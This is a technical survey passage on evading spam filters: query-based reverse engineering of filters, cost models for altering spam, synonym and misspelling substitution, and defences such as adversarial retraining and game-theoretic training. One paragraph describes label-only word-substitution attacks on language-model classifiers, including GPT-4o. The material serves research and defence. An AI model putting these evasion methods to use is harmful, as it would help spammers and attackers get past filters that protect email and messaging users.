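A good word list is meant to work on many messages. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek posed a more exact problem, which they called adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE). The problem is to determine how many queries an attacker needs to get one particular message past the filter with the fewest changes, or with the lowest total under the weighted cost function described earlier. The attacker knows which features the filter uses, has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit any other message to see whether it is blocked.

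A family of filters is ACRE learnable if the attacker can always find a lowest-cost passing message with polynomially many questions. This means the number of questions grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and of the space needed to write down the filter and the two messages. If the attacker can only guarantee a cost within a factor k of the minimum, the family is ACRE k-learnable. The attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the whole filter, but even this smaller goal is out of reach for some filters. If a filter passes exactly two messages and the attacker knows the higher-cost one, the attacker can find the other only by luck or exhaustive search.

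An attacker can learn much more about a linear filter, especially if its features can take any value. With the weights (4, 3) from the earlier example, a passing message that scores −12 reaches the threshold if its first feature rises by 3 or its second by 4. The attacker sees only verdicts, but can find each distance by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, so ten queries narrow the range by a factor of 1,024. The distances 3 and 4 imply that the weights are in the ratio 4 to 3. With the ratios for all features, the attacker knows which single feature to change. Lowd and Meek proved that this method comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost, for any chosen ε, using a polynomial number of queries.

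The method fails on yes/no features, because a word is either present or absent. A word with a small weight changes the verdict only if the rest of the message scores very close to the threshold, and there may be no such message. Suppose three words have weights of 3, 5 and 9, a fourth has a weight of 0.5, and the filter blocks any total above 14. The second and third words add up to exactly 14, so adding the fourth makes the filter block the message. If the limit were 10, no combination of the first three would come close enough for the fourth to change the verdict. Deciding whether such a combination exists among thousands of words is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard.

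A spammer gains nothing by changing words that never affect the filter's verdict. Lowd and Meek's method for yes/no features starts with a message that passes the filter and treats each difference from the spammer's ideal message as a change. It undoes any change that isn't needed to pass, then looks for pairs of changes that a single new one can replace. It repeats these steps until neither works.

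The spammer wants to get a message containing "pills", "free", "offer" and "click" past the invented filter from the previous section. A message with none of the filter's six words scores −0.5 and passes, but it is four changes away from the one the spammer wants to send. Putting back any one of the four words would get it blocked. Putting back "offer" (+1.0) and "click" (+0.8) and adding "thesis" (−1.6) gives a score of −0.3. That message passes and is only three changes away from the original, the minimum possible.

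The method doesn't always find the minimum number of changes, but it never uses more than twice that number. Suppose a passing message existed with fewer than half as many changes as the attacker's. Leaving aside the changes the two messages share, its most useful change would do more than the attacker's two least useful changes combined. The attacker could then have replaced those two changes with that one, so the search would not have stopped. The proof requires every change to count equally.

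The successful attacks on the Hotmail filters all stayed well inside this bound, but they took many questions. With the 23,000-word dictionary, the median attack took 261,000 questions against naive Bayes and 119,000 against logistic regression, and the worst took almost 6.5 million. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse and expected that a spammer who knew the field could use far fewer. Limiting the attacker to 1,000 random dictionary words cut the medians to 23,000 and 9,000, while the median number of changes rose only from 23 to 31 for naive Bayes and from 10 to 12 for logistic regression.

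Those queries disguise only one message, whereas a good word list that takes 69,000 queries to build can be used for a whole campaign. The good word study is a more convincing description of what spammers would actually do, while ACRE is more useful for measuring how much an attacker can learn from a filter's answers.

### Filters with curved boundaries

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory to filters in which either the spam region or the ham region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. These include linear filters and some anomaly detectors that draw a sphere around normal behaviour. Reconstructing a general convex boundary can take exponentially many queries, but their attack evades the filter without doing so.

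When the region a filter labels as spam is convex and the attacker measures changes by a weighted ℓ1 norm, the messages within a given distance of the original spam form a diamond, and each corner differs from the original in exactly one feature. If the filter blocks every corner, convexity guarantees that it also blocks everything inside, so the attacker has to try a larger diamond. If one corner passes, the attacker has a message that evades the filter and can try a smaller diamond. This search finds an attack that changes only one feature, even if the filter is not linear.

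With D features, the diamond has 2D corners. If the attacker knows that the minimum cost lies between 1 and 1,024 and wants to come within 10% of it, seven rounds are enough. For 23,000 features, that is at most 7 × 46,000 = 322,000 questions. Nelson and colleagues also give a version of the search that needs fewer questions, and prove that in the worst case no method can guarantee success with fewer questions than there are features.

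The choice of norm matters a great deal here. For ℓ1 costs, the number of questions stays polynomial whichever of the two regions is convex, although the general method for a convex ham region needs a number that grows roughly as the fifth power of D. For ℓ2 costs with a convex spam region, it can grow exponentially. An attacker who can't see such a filter may therefore find a near-optimal sparse attack much more easily than a near-optimal dense one. (Linear filters are an exception, since an attacker who has measured the weights can calculate either.)

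These results assume that the attacker can submit any combination of feature values, which no email account allows when each feature records only whether a word occurs. Nelson and colleagues present the results as a worst-case analysis. They ignore the attacker's need for secrecy, and admit that searching outwards from the spam itself makes the attacker's intentions easier to guess.

### What limits the questions

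Graham-Cumming's active attack on POPFile took 10,000 messages to a single user to find a small set of words that got spam past the filter. He used web bugs, remote images that report back when someone opens the message, to learn which messages had arrived. Blocking remote images removes this feedback, and he argues that cutting off all feedback, including delivery errors, trivially defeats any active attack. This holds for a private mailbox, but at a public email provider a spammer can open an account and check its inbox to see which messages get through.

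A spammer can learn more from a test account's inbox if other users have the same filter. Lowd and Meek's Hotmail filters used one set of weights for everyone, so a test account would have shown the spammer exactly what the victims' filter did. A personal filter gives some of the strongest ham weights to the names of a user's friends and the vocabulary of the user's work. Paul Graham, whose writing made Bayesian filters popular, argued in 2002 that spammers had no way to work out those words. Wittel and Wu expected spammers to prefer organisations that run a single filter for everyone. The POPFile case shows that personal training is only a partial defence, because people also share many ordinary words.

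Limiting the rate of test messages would hinder the more ambitious attacks most. At one message a minute, finding a list of ordinary good words would take three days (4,262 messages), and finding the strongest words would take 48 days (68,987 messages). By then the filter may well have learned from newer mail. Delaying each answer matters less than limiting the number of answers, since the attacker can test many candidate words at once.

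A filter could also give deliberately unreliable answers, but Lowd and Meek doubted that this would help. If the errors are random, the attacker can repeat each test and average the results. If the errors are more frequent near the threshold, the attacker can use their frequency to judge how close a message is to it. The mistakes also harm legitimate users.

### Query budgets and transfer in recent work

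Current research assumes much smaller query budgets. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on language models used as classifiers, where each query costs money and sending many similar texts may expose the attacker. The attacker sees only the label, as in ACRE, because most commercial services give no confidence scores. Like earlier attacks, the method replaces words with synonyms until the label changes, then looks for a version closer to the original. Guo and colleagues attribute the wasted queries in earlier methods to greedy search. Their method instead keeps sampling different combinations and uses past answers to learn which positions tend to change the label. They report better results than earlier label-only attacks when tested on six models, including GPT-4o.

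A standard way to find a message's most important words is to blank out each one in turn and query the filter again. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, call this impractical for an attacker who has limited access and wants to avoid notice. They instead query the filter once per word to get the spam score of that word alone, and store the scores in a dictionary for use on every later message. This takes fewer queries but ignores context, and it requires a numerical score, whereas ACRE needs only a yes-or-no answer.

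Hotoğlu and colleagues took the word scores from one neural filter and used them to attack six filters, including that one. Against the other five, the attack relied on transfer, the tendency of a change that fools one filter to fool another. Transfer appeals to attackers because they can experiment on their own filter and send nothing to the real one until the attack is ready. The passive word lists of 2005 already worked this way, using public text in place of a filter. Hotoğlu and colleagues also cite earlier work on SMS spam in which messages altered to fool naive Bayes also disrupted logistic regression, decision trees and linear SVMs.

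Attacks do not transfer reliably from one model to another. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that transfer is asymmetric for text: messages that fool model A may fail against model B even when messages that fool B also fool A. Tokenisation, the way a model cuts text into pieces, affects transfer most, followed by the model's architecture. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), by contrast, reports that texts altered by a language model were highly transferable to models not used in the attack. The two findings are compatible if rewording a text depends less on one model's tokenisation than changing a few characters does, but this is a guess.

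Salman and colleagues also tested three messaging apps, commercial spam-detection services and openly available models, using a new SIM card so that the sender's reputation would not affect the verdicts. All were vulnerable to altered messages. Two of the services return a spam score as a whole number on a short scale, which gives an attacker more information than a label alone but much less than an exact probability. As a defence, the researchers combined models that tokenise text differently and blocked a message even if only a minority of the models classified it as spam. An attacker then has to fool nearly all of them. This made evasion considerably harder but also blocked more legitimate messages, and the researchers advise against the strictest settings for traffic such as bank messages and one-time passwords.

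## Keeping the message readable and profitable

Attackers in these models work under a limit on changes, either a fixed budget or a penalty for each change. Researchers have used this limit to represent at least four of the spammer's goals: keeping the text readable, preserving its sales content, making the changes with little effort, and avoiding suspicion. An edit that does no harm to one goal can ruin another, so a single count of changed features is unlikely to measure all four.

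### Four things a limit can protect

Readability depends on where the changes are as well as how many there are. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, observe that spammers usually put good words in a block at the beginning or end of the email, so that the pitch stays legible. Adding a hundred words in a block at the bottom probably hurts readability less than scattering ten through the sentences.

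The sales content is the product, the price and the way to buy. A message can read perfectly well without them and sell nothing.

Effort is a weak reason for a spammer to make few changes to a message. A spammer edits a template once and sends it millions of times, and a program can append 100 words as easily as ten. Effort does matter if someone makes the changes by hand. Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, assumed that evasion was largely manual work and knew of no general tool that automated it. Effort is a better reason to send few test messages, since each test may require sending a real batch of email.

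A stealthy message avoids suspicion from the recipient, who may delete or report an odd message, and from any other detectors it has to pass. Vorobeychik mentions attack models that add a constraint for this, such as requiring the altered input to resemble the training data. Stealth can conflict with readability. One defence from Jorgensen and colleagues splits each email in half and blocks it if either half looks like spam, so a block of good words at the bottom no longer outweighs the sales pitch at the top. They concede that a spammer could evade this by placing the words differently, but mixing them into the pitch would make it harder to read.

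### What altered spam earns

Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, express the damage to the message as lost profit. They argue that altered spam draws fewer responses, and let the profit from each message that gets through fall in proportion to the change:

profit = g − a × (ℓ1 size of the change)

Here g, which they set to 1, is the profit from an unaltered message, and a is the loss per unit of change. In their simulation, each message has six numerical attributes. The spammer chooses one way of altering all the spam, and the filter's owner then fits the best filter to the altered mail. The table shows the spammer's average profit per message sent, counting blocked messages as zero.

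| Cost of blocking ham, relative to passing spam | No alteration | Altered, a = 0 | Altered, a = 0.2 | Altered, a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.495 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.310 | 0.843 | 0.316 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.610 | 0.983 | 0.625 | 0.623 |

Altering a message raises the spammer's profit considerably when the changes cause no loss. A loss of 0.2 per unit removes almost all of that gain, so the spammer has little reason to alter the message.

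However, a loss of 0.2 is large for these data. The average spam and ham messages differ by a total of 4.67 across the six attributes, so turning one into the other would cost 93% of the profit. Kantarcioglu and colleagues also assumed the drop in responses rather than measuring it. Their simulation shows that such a drop could deter spammers from altering their messages, but not how many buyers a real spammer loses by changing ten words.

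Measured response rates are extremely low. *value of spam* (2008), a blog post about a study by researchers from Berkeley and San Diego, reports 28 sales from 350 million messages. The researchers were watching only about 1.5% of the spam, so total revenue could have reached $3.5 million a year. They thought the profit margin might be so small that spammers had to pay attention to the details of their campaigns. Losing one of the 28 buyers would have reduced the revenue from those sales by almost 4%.

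Jorgensen and colleagues cite a higher estimate, in which a response rate of 0.001% could yield $25,000 on a $50 product. That would take 500 sales, which at that rate requires 50 million messages. At the rate in the Berkeley and San Diego study, 50 million messages would produce four sales, worth $200.

Even with thin margins, a spammer may earn more by changing a message heavily. Sales depend on the share of messages delivered multiplied by the share of delivered messages that lead to a purchase. Suppose a filter passes 1% of the original messages and 50% of an altered version. The altered version earns more even if each delivered copy is only a tenth as likely to make a sale, and the two versions earn the same if it is a fiftieth as likely. A spammer facing a good filter can therefore accept a badly damaged pitch if nothing better gets through. Readability matters more when the spammer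 is choosing between two altered versions that both reach the inbox.

### Words the spammer has to keep

A spammer who sells pills has to keep the word "pills" in the message, so evading the hypothetical six-word filter takes four changes instead of three.

Protecting a second word may or may not make evasion harder, depending on the word.

| Words that must stay | Fewest changes needed | Resulting score |
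|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | −0.3 |
| "pills" | 4 | −0.5 |
| "pills" and "click" | 4 | −0.5 |
| "pills" and "offer" | 4 | −0.3 |
| "pills" and "free" | evasion impossible | 0.2 at best |

With the many ham words of a real filter, a spammer would rarely run out of options this quickly.

Lowd and Meek's weighted cost can protect a word in this way, but someone has to choose a weight for every word. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) simplifies part of the problem by assuming that each spam message in the training data is what its sender would send if there were no filter, and measuring changes from that message. But real spam may already contain good words and misspellings meant to get past an earlier filter, in which case it isn't what the sender would have sent without one.

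### How well the count matches what a reader sees

Counting changed features can greatly overestimate or underestimate the effect on the reader. The examples below assume that features are yes/no, that the filter's vocabulary includes every word used, and that none of the added words are already in the message.

| Edit | Features changed | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the product's name | 1 | May not know what is for sale |
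| Replace "money" with "cash" | 2 | Almost none |
| Add 100 ordinary words below the pitch | 100 | Pitch intact, but the email looks odd |
| Add 100 words that only the filter reads | 100 | None |

Spammers do use the method in the last row. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) describes attackers who insert content that email filters can read but recipients can't see. Recipients see the same email however many words the attacker adds, so limiting the number of changes wouldn't help readability or sales. It might still help with stealth, since a large amount of hidden text is itself suspicious. A filter that read only the visible text would ignore the added words.

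Spammers can also add large amounts of visible text. Jorgensen and colleagues describe an experiment by Webb and others (2005), who combined spam with portions of legitimate messages in ratios from 2:1 to 1:2. The accuracy of four filters, which had been as high as 98% on normal mail, fell to between 50% and 75%. Such an attack changes many features but leaves the whole pitch in the email.

Vorobeychik says that arbitrarily changing even a few words in a message would typically fail to preserve its meaning. One alternative to counting changed words is to represent words by embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. The distance between the original words and their replacements then reflects changes in meaning better than the count does. He adds that this still does not adequately capture the meaning of whole sentences, since replacing each word with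 a near neighbour can produce a sentence with a different meaning.

### From a list of features to a real email

An attack that changes a feature list is useful only if the spammer can write an email with the resulting features. Sometimes no such email exists. Suppose a filter has one feature for the word "free" and another for the phrase "free offer". An attack might switch off "free" and leave "free offer" on, but an email can't contain the phrase without the word.

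One edit to the text can also change several features. Removing "free" from "free offer" switches off the features for both the word and the phrase, which counts as two changes. A spammer may also make many edits without changing any features. If a filter uses 500 words as its features, the spammer can rewrite everything else in the message without affecting the count.

Some features in Sahami and colleagues' early filter are easier for a sender to change than others. Sending an email at another hour changes a feature without altering the text. Sending it from another type of domain may also change only one feature, but the sender needs access to a suitable account or server. Kantarcioglu and colleagues argue that filters should rely on attributes that are expensive to change. They credit checks on senders' IP addresses and blocks on outgoing mail from home computers with reducing the proportion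 of spam in 2005, when the value of content filtering was still disputed.

A list of word features leaves out word order, so researchers can't tell from it whether the altered text makes sense. A feature-level attack that evades the filter therefore shows only that the filter has a weakness. To show that a spammer can profit from it, researchers have to write the email and check that it still conveys the offer.

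### Replacing a word with its equivalent

Li and Vorobeychik address what they call feature cross-substitution, in which a spammer replaces a word with a synonym, such as "money" with "cash", or changes a few letters, as in "claerance" for "clearance". The reader still understands the offer, but the usual ℓ1 cost counts both the removal of the old word and the addition of the new one.

Their alternative gives each feature i a class Fᵢ of features that can do the same job. Write xᵃ for the original message, x for the altered one and aᵢ for the importance of feature i. The cost of the changes is then

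Σᵢ min aᵢ |xⱼ − xᵢᵃ|

where the minimum runs over those features j in Fᵢ that the spammer has changed. A class in which nothing has changed adds no cost.

Suppose the original message contains "money" but not "cash", the two words form a class, and both have an importance of 1. If the spammer replaces "money" with "cash", the formula for the feature "money" compares the new value of "cash" with the old value of "money". Both are 1, so the difference is zero. For the feature "cash", it compares the new value of "money" with the old value of "cash". Both are 0, so that difference is also zero.

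| Altered message contains | Ordinary ℓ1 cost | Cost with classes |
|---|---|---|
| "money" only | 0 | 0 |
| "cash" only | 2 | 0 |
| neither | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Substitution makes the invented filter much easier to evade. Replacing "pills" with "tablets", a word the filter does not measure, lowers the score by 2.0 while still naming the product. Replacing the other three spam words with equivalents too lowers the score to −0.5, so the message passes with no good words added. The class-based cost is zero if all four replacements count as equivalent.

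When Li and Vorobeychik simulated attacks using letter substitutions on the Enron email collection, the class-based cost was much lower than the ℓ1 cost, and the gap grew with the size of the classes. A spammer with a fixed cost budget can therefore evade the filter more often than the ℓ1 cost suggests.

Giving replacements no penalty probably goes too far in the other direction. One misspelling may be harmless, but an email with every word misspelled looks ridiculous. Letter substitution is also a poor guide to meaning in short words, since changing two letters turns "cash" into "wish", and a rule that allows four substitutions would make all four-letter words equivalent. In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, the journal version of the work, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) allow up to four substitutions and find that larger classes of equivalent words raise the filters' error.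 Part of that increase may come from replacements that no reader would accept.

### Why a smaller feature set made evasion easier

Filter designers often discard features that add little to accuracy, because a filter with fewer weights to learn is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. If "money" and "cash" usually occur in the same spam messages, for example, dropping "cash" barely reduces accuracy until spammers react by replacing "money" with "cash", which the filter now ignores.

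Li and Vorobeychik tested this in 2014 on two email collections and a set of web advertisements. They ranked features by the difference between their frequencies in malicious and legitimate examples, and trained classifiers on different numbers of the top-ranked features.

| Data | Training examples | Test examples | Legitimate to malicious | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 3,172 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 5 to 1,000 |
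| Ling-spam email | 1,158 | 289 | 5 to 1 | 5 to 500 |
| Web advertisements | 476 | 119 | 1 to 4 | 5 to 200 |

For each set, they trained naive Bayes, a linear SVM, a nonlinear SVM and a neural network, then simulated a spammer using an extended version of Lowd and Meek's search. The spammer could make only a limited number of queries and could alter the message only so far. If no alteration within those limits passed, it sent the original message.

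Without an attack, the error was typically lowest with a moderate number of features, which is where a designer would normally stop. Under attack, the lowest error tended to require more features, whether or not the spammer could substitute features without penalty. When much of the traffic was malicious, evasion could account for most of the errors. Substitution could increase the error further.

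Extra features stop a spammer from substituting one word for another only if the filter learns useful weights for them in training. A misspelling that no spammer has used before won't appear in the training mail, so a longer list of known words won't help the filter recognise it. The results suggest that discarding too many features is risky, but not that adding features always makes a filter safer.

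### Grouping equivalent words

Equivalence-based classification, the simpler of the two remedies Li and Vorobeychik proposed in 2014, combines each class of equivalent words into one feature, which is 1 if any word in the class occurs. If the features measure word frequencies, it combines the frequencies within each class. If "pills" and "tablets" share a feature with a weight of +2.0 in the invented filter, swapping them leaves the score at 4.8. The spammer who wants to keep the product's name must again make four changes.

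On the Enron data, this method often did significantly better than two versions of an earlier game-based defence by Brückner and Scheffer. It did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, where even an ordinary SVM had a fairly low error rate.

Grouping helps only against replacements the designer anticipated. It also discards differences between words in the same class, and those differences may be useful for recognising ham. For example, if letter substitution puts "cash" and "wish" together, a birthday greeting activates the same feature as an offer of money. The spammer can also still add good words from other classes.

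### Training against the spammer's reply

Li and Vorobeychik's other remedy chooses the filter's weights by predicting how spammers will respond to them. They call it the Stackelberg game multi-adversary model, or SMA. A Stackelberg game is one in which one player moves first and the other responds after seeing the move. Here the filter moves first, and each spam message in the training data represents a separate spammer. The weights should minimise

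α × (loss on ham) + (1 − α) × (loss on altered spam) + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The loss is the hinge loss that SVMs use, and α sets the relative importance of errors on ham and on spam. The last term is an ℓ1 regulariser, which favours weights of exactly zero. A word that looks redundant in ordinary training can get a nonzero weight here, because otherwise the spammer could easily use it as a replacement.

Choosing the weights is difficult because the altered spam depends on them. Li and Vorobeychik express the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. A 0/1 variable for each spammer and each possible attack records whether the spammer uses that attack. Under these conditions, the spammer chooses the attack that gets past the classifier with the least change to the message, or sends the original if that change exceeds the spammer's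 limit.

Listing every possible attack would make the program far too large, so the method starts with a few random attacks and finds the best weights against them. It then computes new attacks on those weights, adds them to the list and solves the program again, repeating these steps until no new attacks appear. To reduce the number of spammers, it groups similar spam messages into 100 clusters and uses the average of each. In the experiments, 80 to 100 clusters were enough for nearly the best performance.

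SMA had lower error than the ordinary SVM and both versions of the earlier game-based defence on all three data sets. Li and Vorobeychik tested one simulated spammer with a cost budget of 5 and five queries, and another with a budget of 20 and ten queries. As the query budget grew, SMA gave nonzero weights to more features, which fits their finding that stronger attackers call for larger feature sets. The tests favoured SMA somewhat, because the simulated spammers behaved much like those assumed in its training.

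The journal version compared SMA with an SVM whose ℓ∞ regulariser makes the weights more even, and SMA again performed significantly better. But SMA could handle only dozens of features, which is a severe limitation for a spam filter, particularly since the earlier experiments support using more features.

Li and Vorobeychik therefore proposed RAD (retraining with adversarial examples), which can handle thousands. It trains an ordinary classifier, computes an attack on it for each spam message, adds the altered messages to the training data as spam, and trains again. The loop stops when it produces no new attacks, which took between 5 and 20 rounds in their experiments. RAD performed nearly as well as SMA, works with any learning algorithm, and did not appear to do significant harm when nobody attacked the filter.

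Running the loop until it stops guarantees that the training loss does not understate the final filter's loss on the attacked training data. By then, the training data contain every attack that the modeled spammers would make on that filter, so the training loss includes the loss from those attacks. It may overstate the loss because it also includes losses from earlier attacks. The guarantee fails if a real spammer finds better attacks than the program did. It also assumes that the model describes the spammer correctly, although RAD tolerated several kinds of modeling error well in the 2018 experiments.

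### How people edit spam

Ke and colleagues studied how people alter spam. They recruited 265 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each one or two of ten spam and phishing emails to edit. Participants could submit up to 20 versions of an email to a naive Bayes filter with 500 word features. After each attempt, they learned whether the filter had blocked the email and, if it had passed, got a score for its similarity to the original. Their best score determined their pay, between $1 and $5 per task.

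Half of the scoring rules did not penalize replacing a word with a synonym or with a word that differed by one or two characters. The other half used the ordinary ℓ1 cost. Removing the penalty raised the average score by 25%, from 24.0 to 30.1. In a second version of the experiment, where the filter reversed its classification 10% of the time, the gain was only 3%, too small to distinguish from chance.

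Synonyms made up less than 3% of all edits, while character substitutions made up more than 45%. Some of these were accidental, since many short words differ by only a letter or two. But over 22% of the two-character substitutions produced words that are not in the dictionary, which suggests deliberate misspelling. Models in which spammers only replace words with synonyms may therefore leave out the most common kind of substitution.

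With the reliable filter, participants added or deleted an average of nearly 48 words per submission. Only the filter's features counted toward the score, so participants could rewrite other words without losing money. An attack can therefore change few of the filter's features and still substantially rewrite the message.

The experiment also supports the warning about small feature sets. Emails were harder to disguise when a larger share of their words were features in the filter. In a statistical model of the submissions to the unreliable filter, raising that share by ten percentage points roughly doubled the odds that the filter would block a submission. However, the experiment used only ten original emails, and some may have been easier to disguise for other reasons.

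Ke and colleagues used the results to build a model that predicts which words a person will change and whether they will replace them with something else. Its average scores were close to the participants', at 29.9 against 26.9 with the reliable filter and 20.8 against 20.3 with the unreliable one. Vorobeychik points out that a defender can train a filter on attacks from such a model instead of attacks optimised by a program.

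The participants were paid for staying close to a template, not for selling anything, and they were not professional spammers. No recipients judged whether the offers in their versions were still clear or tempting. In some later experiments on neural classifiers, people judged machine-rewritten text, but agreeing that two texts mean the same thing doesn't show that anyone would buy from the altered one. The 28 pharmacy sales were real responses to spam, but they don't show how an altered pitch sells compared with the original. Measuring how many sales an edit loses would require sending both versions to similar recipients and counting the sales from each.

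## The game between spammer and filter, with dense and with sparse changes

People who run spam filters retrain them when spam changes, and spammers then change it again. Game theory models the two sides as players who each choose moves with the other's in mind. The term "sparse feature attack" comes from one such model, which was proposed as a correction to earlier games in which the spammer could change every feature.

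### One shift for all the spam

Liu and Chawla (2010) built one of those earlier games in *Mining Adversarial Patterns via Regularized Loss Minimization*. Their adversary makes a single decision, a list of numbers α with one entry per feature, and adds that list to the features of every spam message. The filter's owner then trains new weights w on the ham and the shifted spam. The game is

max over α of min over w: (1/n) Σ loss(yᵢ, w·x̃ᵢ) + λ wᵀw − λ′ αᵀα

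where x̃ᵢ is xᵢ + α for a spam message and plain xᵢ for ham. The first term is the filter's average loss on the n training messages. The second is the usual squared ℓ2 penalty on the weights, and the third is what the adversary pays for the shift. For any given α, the filter's owner chooses the weights that make the total as small as possible. The adversary chooses the α for which that smallest total is as large as possible.

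Liu and Chawla solve the game by letting the players take turns. The procedure starts with α at zero and trains an ordinary filter. In each round, it holds the weights fixed, finds the shift that gives the adversary the highest payoff, retrains the filter on the shifted spam, and compares the adversary's payoff with the previous round's. It repeats this until the payoff stops rising, then keeps the current weights.

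The penalty αᵀα is the squared ℓ2 norm, so the attack is dense. The best shift against a fixed linear filter changes every feature in proportion to its weight.

Liu and Chawla tested the game on synthetic and real data, including spam, and found that classifiers trained through it were more robust than ordinary ones.

The spam experiment tested the filters on spam that happened to arrive, not on attacks made for the experiment. Some of the changes in that spam may have come from new products and senders rather than from attempts to evade a filter. The test also can't show whether real spammers make dense changes.

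The payoff is also odd for a spammer because the game is zero-sum, meaning that each player gains whatever the other loses. If the retrained filter blocks more ham, the adversary's payoff rises, even though a spammer earns nothing from someone else's lost mail. Wang (2015), in *Robust and Adversarial Data Mining*, objects that zero-sum games of this type overestimate the adversary's malice, because a filter's loss isn't necessarily a spammer's gain.

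### Does taking turns find the best shift?

The procedure relies on the adversary's problem being concave, which means that the payoff, plotted against the shift, forms a single hill. An adversary who keeps increasing the payoff then reaches its maximum. If the filter's problem is also convex (a single valley), the game has a pair of choices where neither player gains by changing only their own, and it makes no difference who goes first. Liu and Chawla claim that the adversary's problem is concave, but this holds only under certain conditions.

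The loss works against it. Loss functions used in training are convex in the score, and the adversary is trying to maximise the loss, so that part of the payoff curves upwards like a valley. Only the penalty curves downwards, and it has to win. For logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)) on a spam message, the upward curvature is never more than ¼ per squared unit of score. If a share p of the training mail is spam, concavity is certain when

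λ′ ≥ p × wᵀw / 8

With weights (4, 3) and half the mail spam, λ′ must be at least 25/16, or about 1.6. Below that value, the payoff's curvature can have the wrong sign. Doubling the weights quadruples the minimum λ′, so a value large enough for one round of the game may be too small for the next.

Training limits the size of the weights. A filter with all weights at zero has a logistic loss of ln 2 per message, so λwᵀw never exceeds ln 2 in a trained filter. Concavity therefore holds in every round if λ × λ′ is at least 0.087p. With λ = 0.01 and half the mail spam, this condition requires a λ′ of at least about 4.3, which may be a much heavier penalty than a modeller would choose for a spammer.

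No penalty makes the hinge loss work, because its slope jumps where the score of a spam message falls below 1, and a squared penalty has no such jump to cancel it.

If a spam message has a score of 2, its one feature has a weight of 1, and λ′ = 0.2, then lowering the feature by t gives the adversary a payoff of max(0, t − 1) − 0.2t². Reductions up to t = 1 only lower the payoff, because the message still scores at least 1 and the first term stays at zero while the penalty grows. The payoff is −0.2 at t = 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at t = 2.5. An adversary who starts at t = 0 and moves only when the next small step raises the payoff will therefore stay there, even though a large reduction would raise it.

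The measurements are still valid, and classifiers trained through the game were more robust than ordinary ones. But the procedure may stop at a shift that isn't the adversary's best, so its outcome may not be an equilibrium.

Replacing the squared penalty with an ℓ1 penalty to make this adversary sparse worsens the problem. For a shift of t units in any fixed direction, the loss is convex in t and the ℓ1 penalty grows linearly, so the payoff is convex in t. A convex function on an interval reaches its maximum at an endpoint, so the best attack in that direction is either no change or the largest change allowed.

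In the last example, an ℓ1 penalty of 0.2 per unit gives a payoff of 0.8t − 1 once t exceeds 1. This is positive above t = 1.25 and rises without bound, so the modeller has to impose a limit, which alone determines how far the spammer goes. The form of the limit also affects how many features change. If it applies to the ℓ1 total, an optimal attack puts the whole change into one feature, but if each feature has its own limit, the attack may push several features to their limits.

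### A spammer who wants to get through

The sparse game avoids this difficulty by giving the spammer a different aim. Wang's thesis sets it out in a chapter based on the 2014 paper that introduced sparse feature attacks. The adversary still adds one α to all the spam, but no longer tries to maximise the filter's loss. It pretends that its messages are ham and minimises the loss they would then cause:

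α* = argmin over α: (1/n₊) Σ loss(−1, w·(xᵢ + α)) + λ_α ‖α‖

The sum runs over the n₊ spam messages, and −1 is the label for ham. The norm at the end is ℓ1 for a sparse attack and ℓ2 for a dense one. The filter's owner minimises the sum of the average loss on the shifted spam, the average loss on ham, and an ℓ1 or ℓ2 penalty on the weights.

For logistic loss, minimising the loss under the wrong label, as Wang's adversary does, is quite different from maximising it under the right label, as the zero-sum adversary does. Under the zero-sum objective, once a message has passed the filter, each further unit of score gains the adversary more than the last, with the gain approaching one unit of loss. Under Wang's objective, the gain shrinks towards zero once the message looks like ham, which suits a spammer who wants the message delivered rather than one who wants to make the filter's error as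 large as possible. Wang's objective also makes the adversary's problem a convex minimisation, so the solution is no longer driven to a limit and standard solvers can find the optimum.

The formula also gives the size and shape of the attack. With an ℓ1 penalty and a linear filter, each attack changes only the feature with the largest absolute weight (leaving aside ties). For logistic loss, the spammer keeps going until

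average spam probability × largest absolute weight = λ_α

where the spam probability is the filter's own estimate for the altered messages.

Suppose the largest weight is 2 and every spam message scores 3, which the filter converts to a 95% probability of spam. With a penalty of 1 per unit of change, the spammer changes the feature by 1.5, which lowers the score to 0 and the probability to 50%. With a penalty of 0.4, the spammer lowers the score to −1.39 and the probability to 20%, which leaves a margin of safety. With a penalty above about 1.9, the spammer leaves the feature unchanged. The same formula gives all three outcomes, without a separate limit on the change.

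With an ℓ2 penalty, the spammer again changes every feature in proportion to its weight.

### How the sparse game proceeds

Wang describes the game as a bilevel problem, an optimisation that contains another optimisation as one of its constraints. The filter's owner should choose weights knowing how α* will depend on them. But Wang runs a simpler algorithm, which trains a filter, computes the best α against it, adds α to the spam, retrains, and repeats. The retraining doesn't account for the spammer's next move.

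If the game went on indefinitely, Wang expects, the spam and the ham would almost overlap, and the resulting filter would be the worst of all. The algorithm therefore keeps a running total of the ℓ1 sizes of the shifts and stops when it exceeds a budget:

budget = d × λ* / √n

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of training messages, and λ* is the ℓ1 regularisation strength that works best in cross-validation. The cross-validation trains on earlier messages and tests on later ones.

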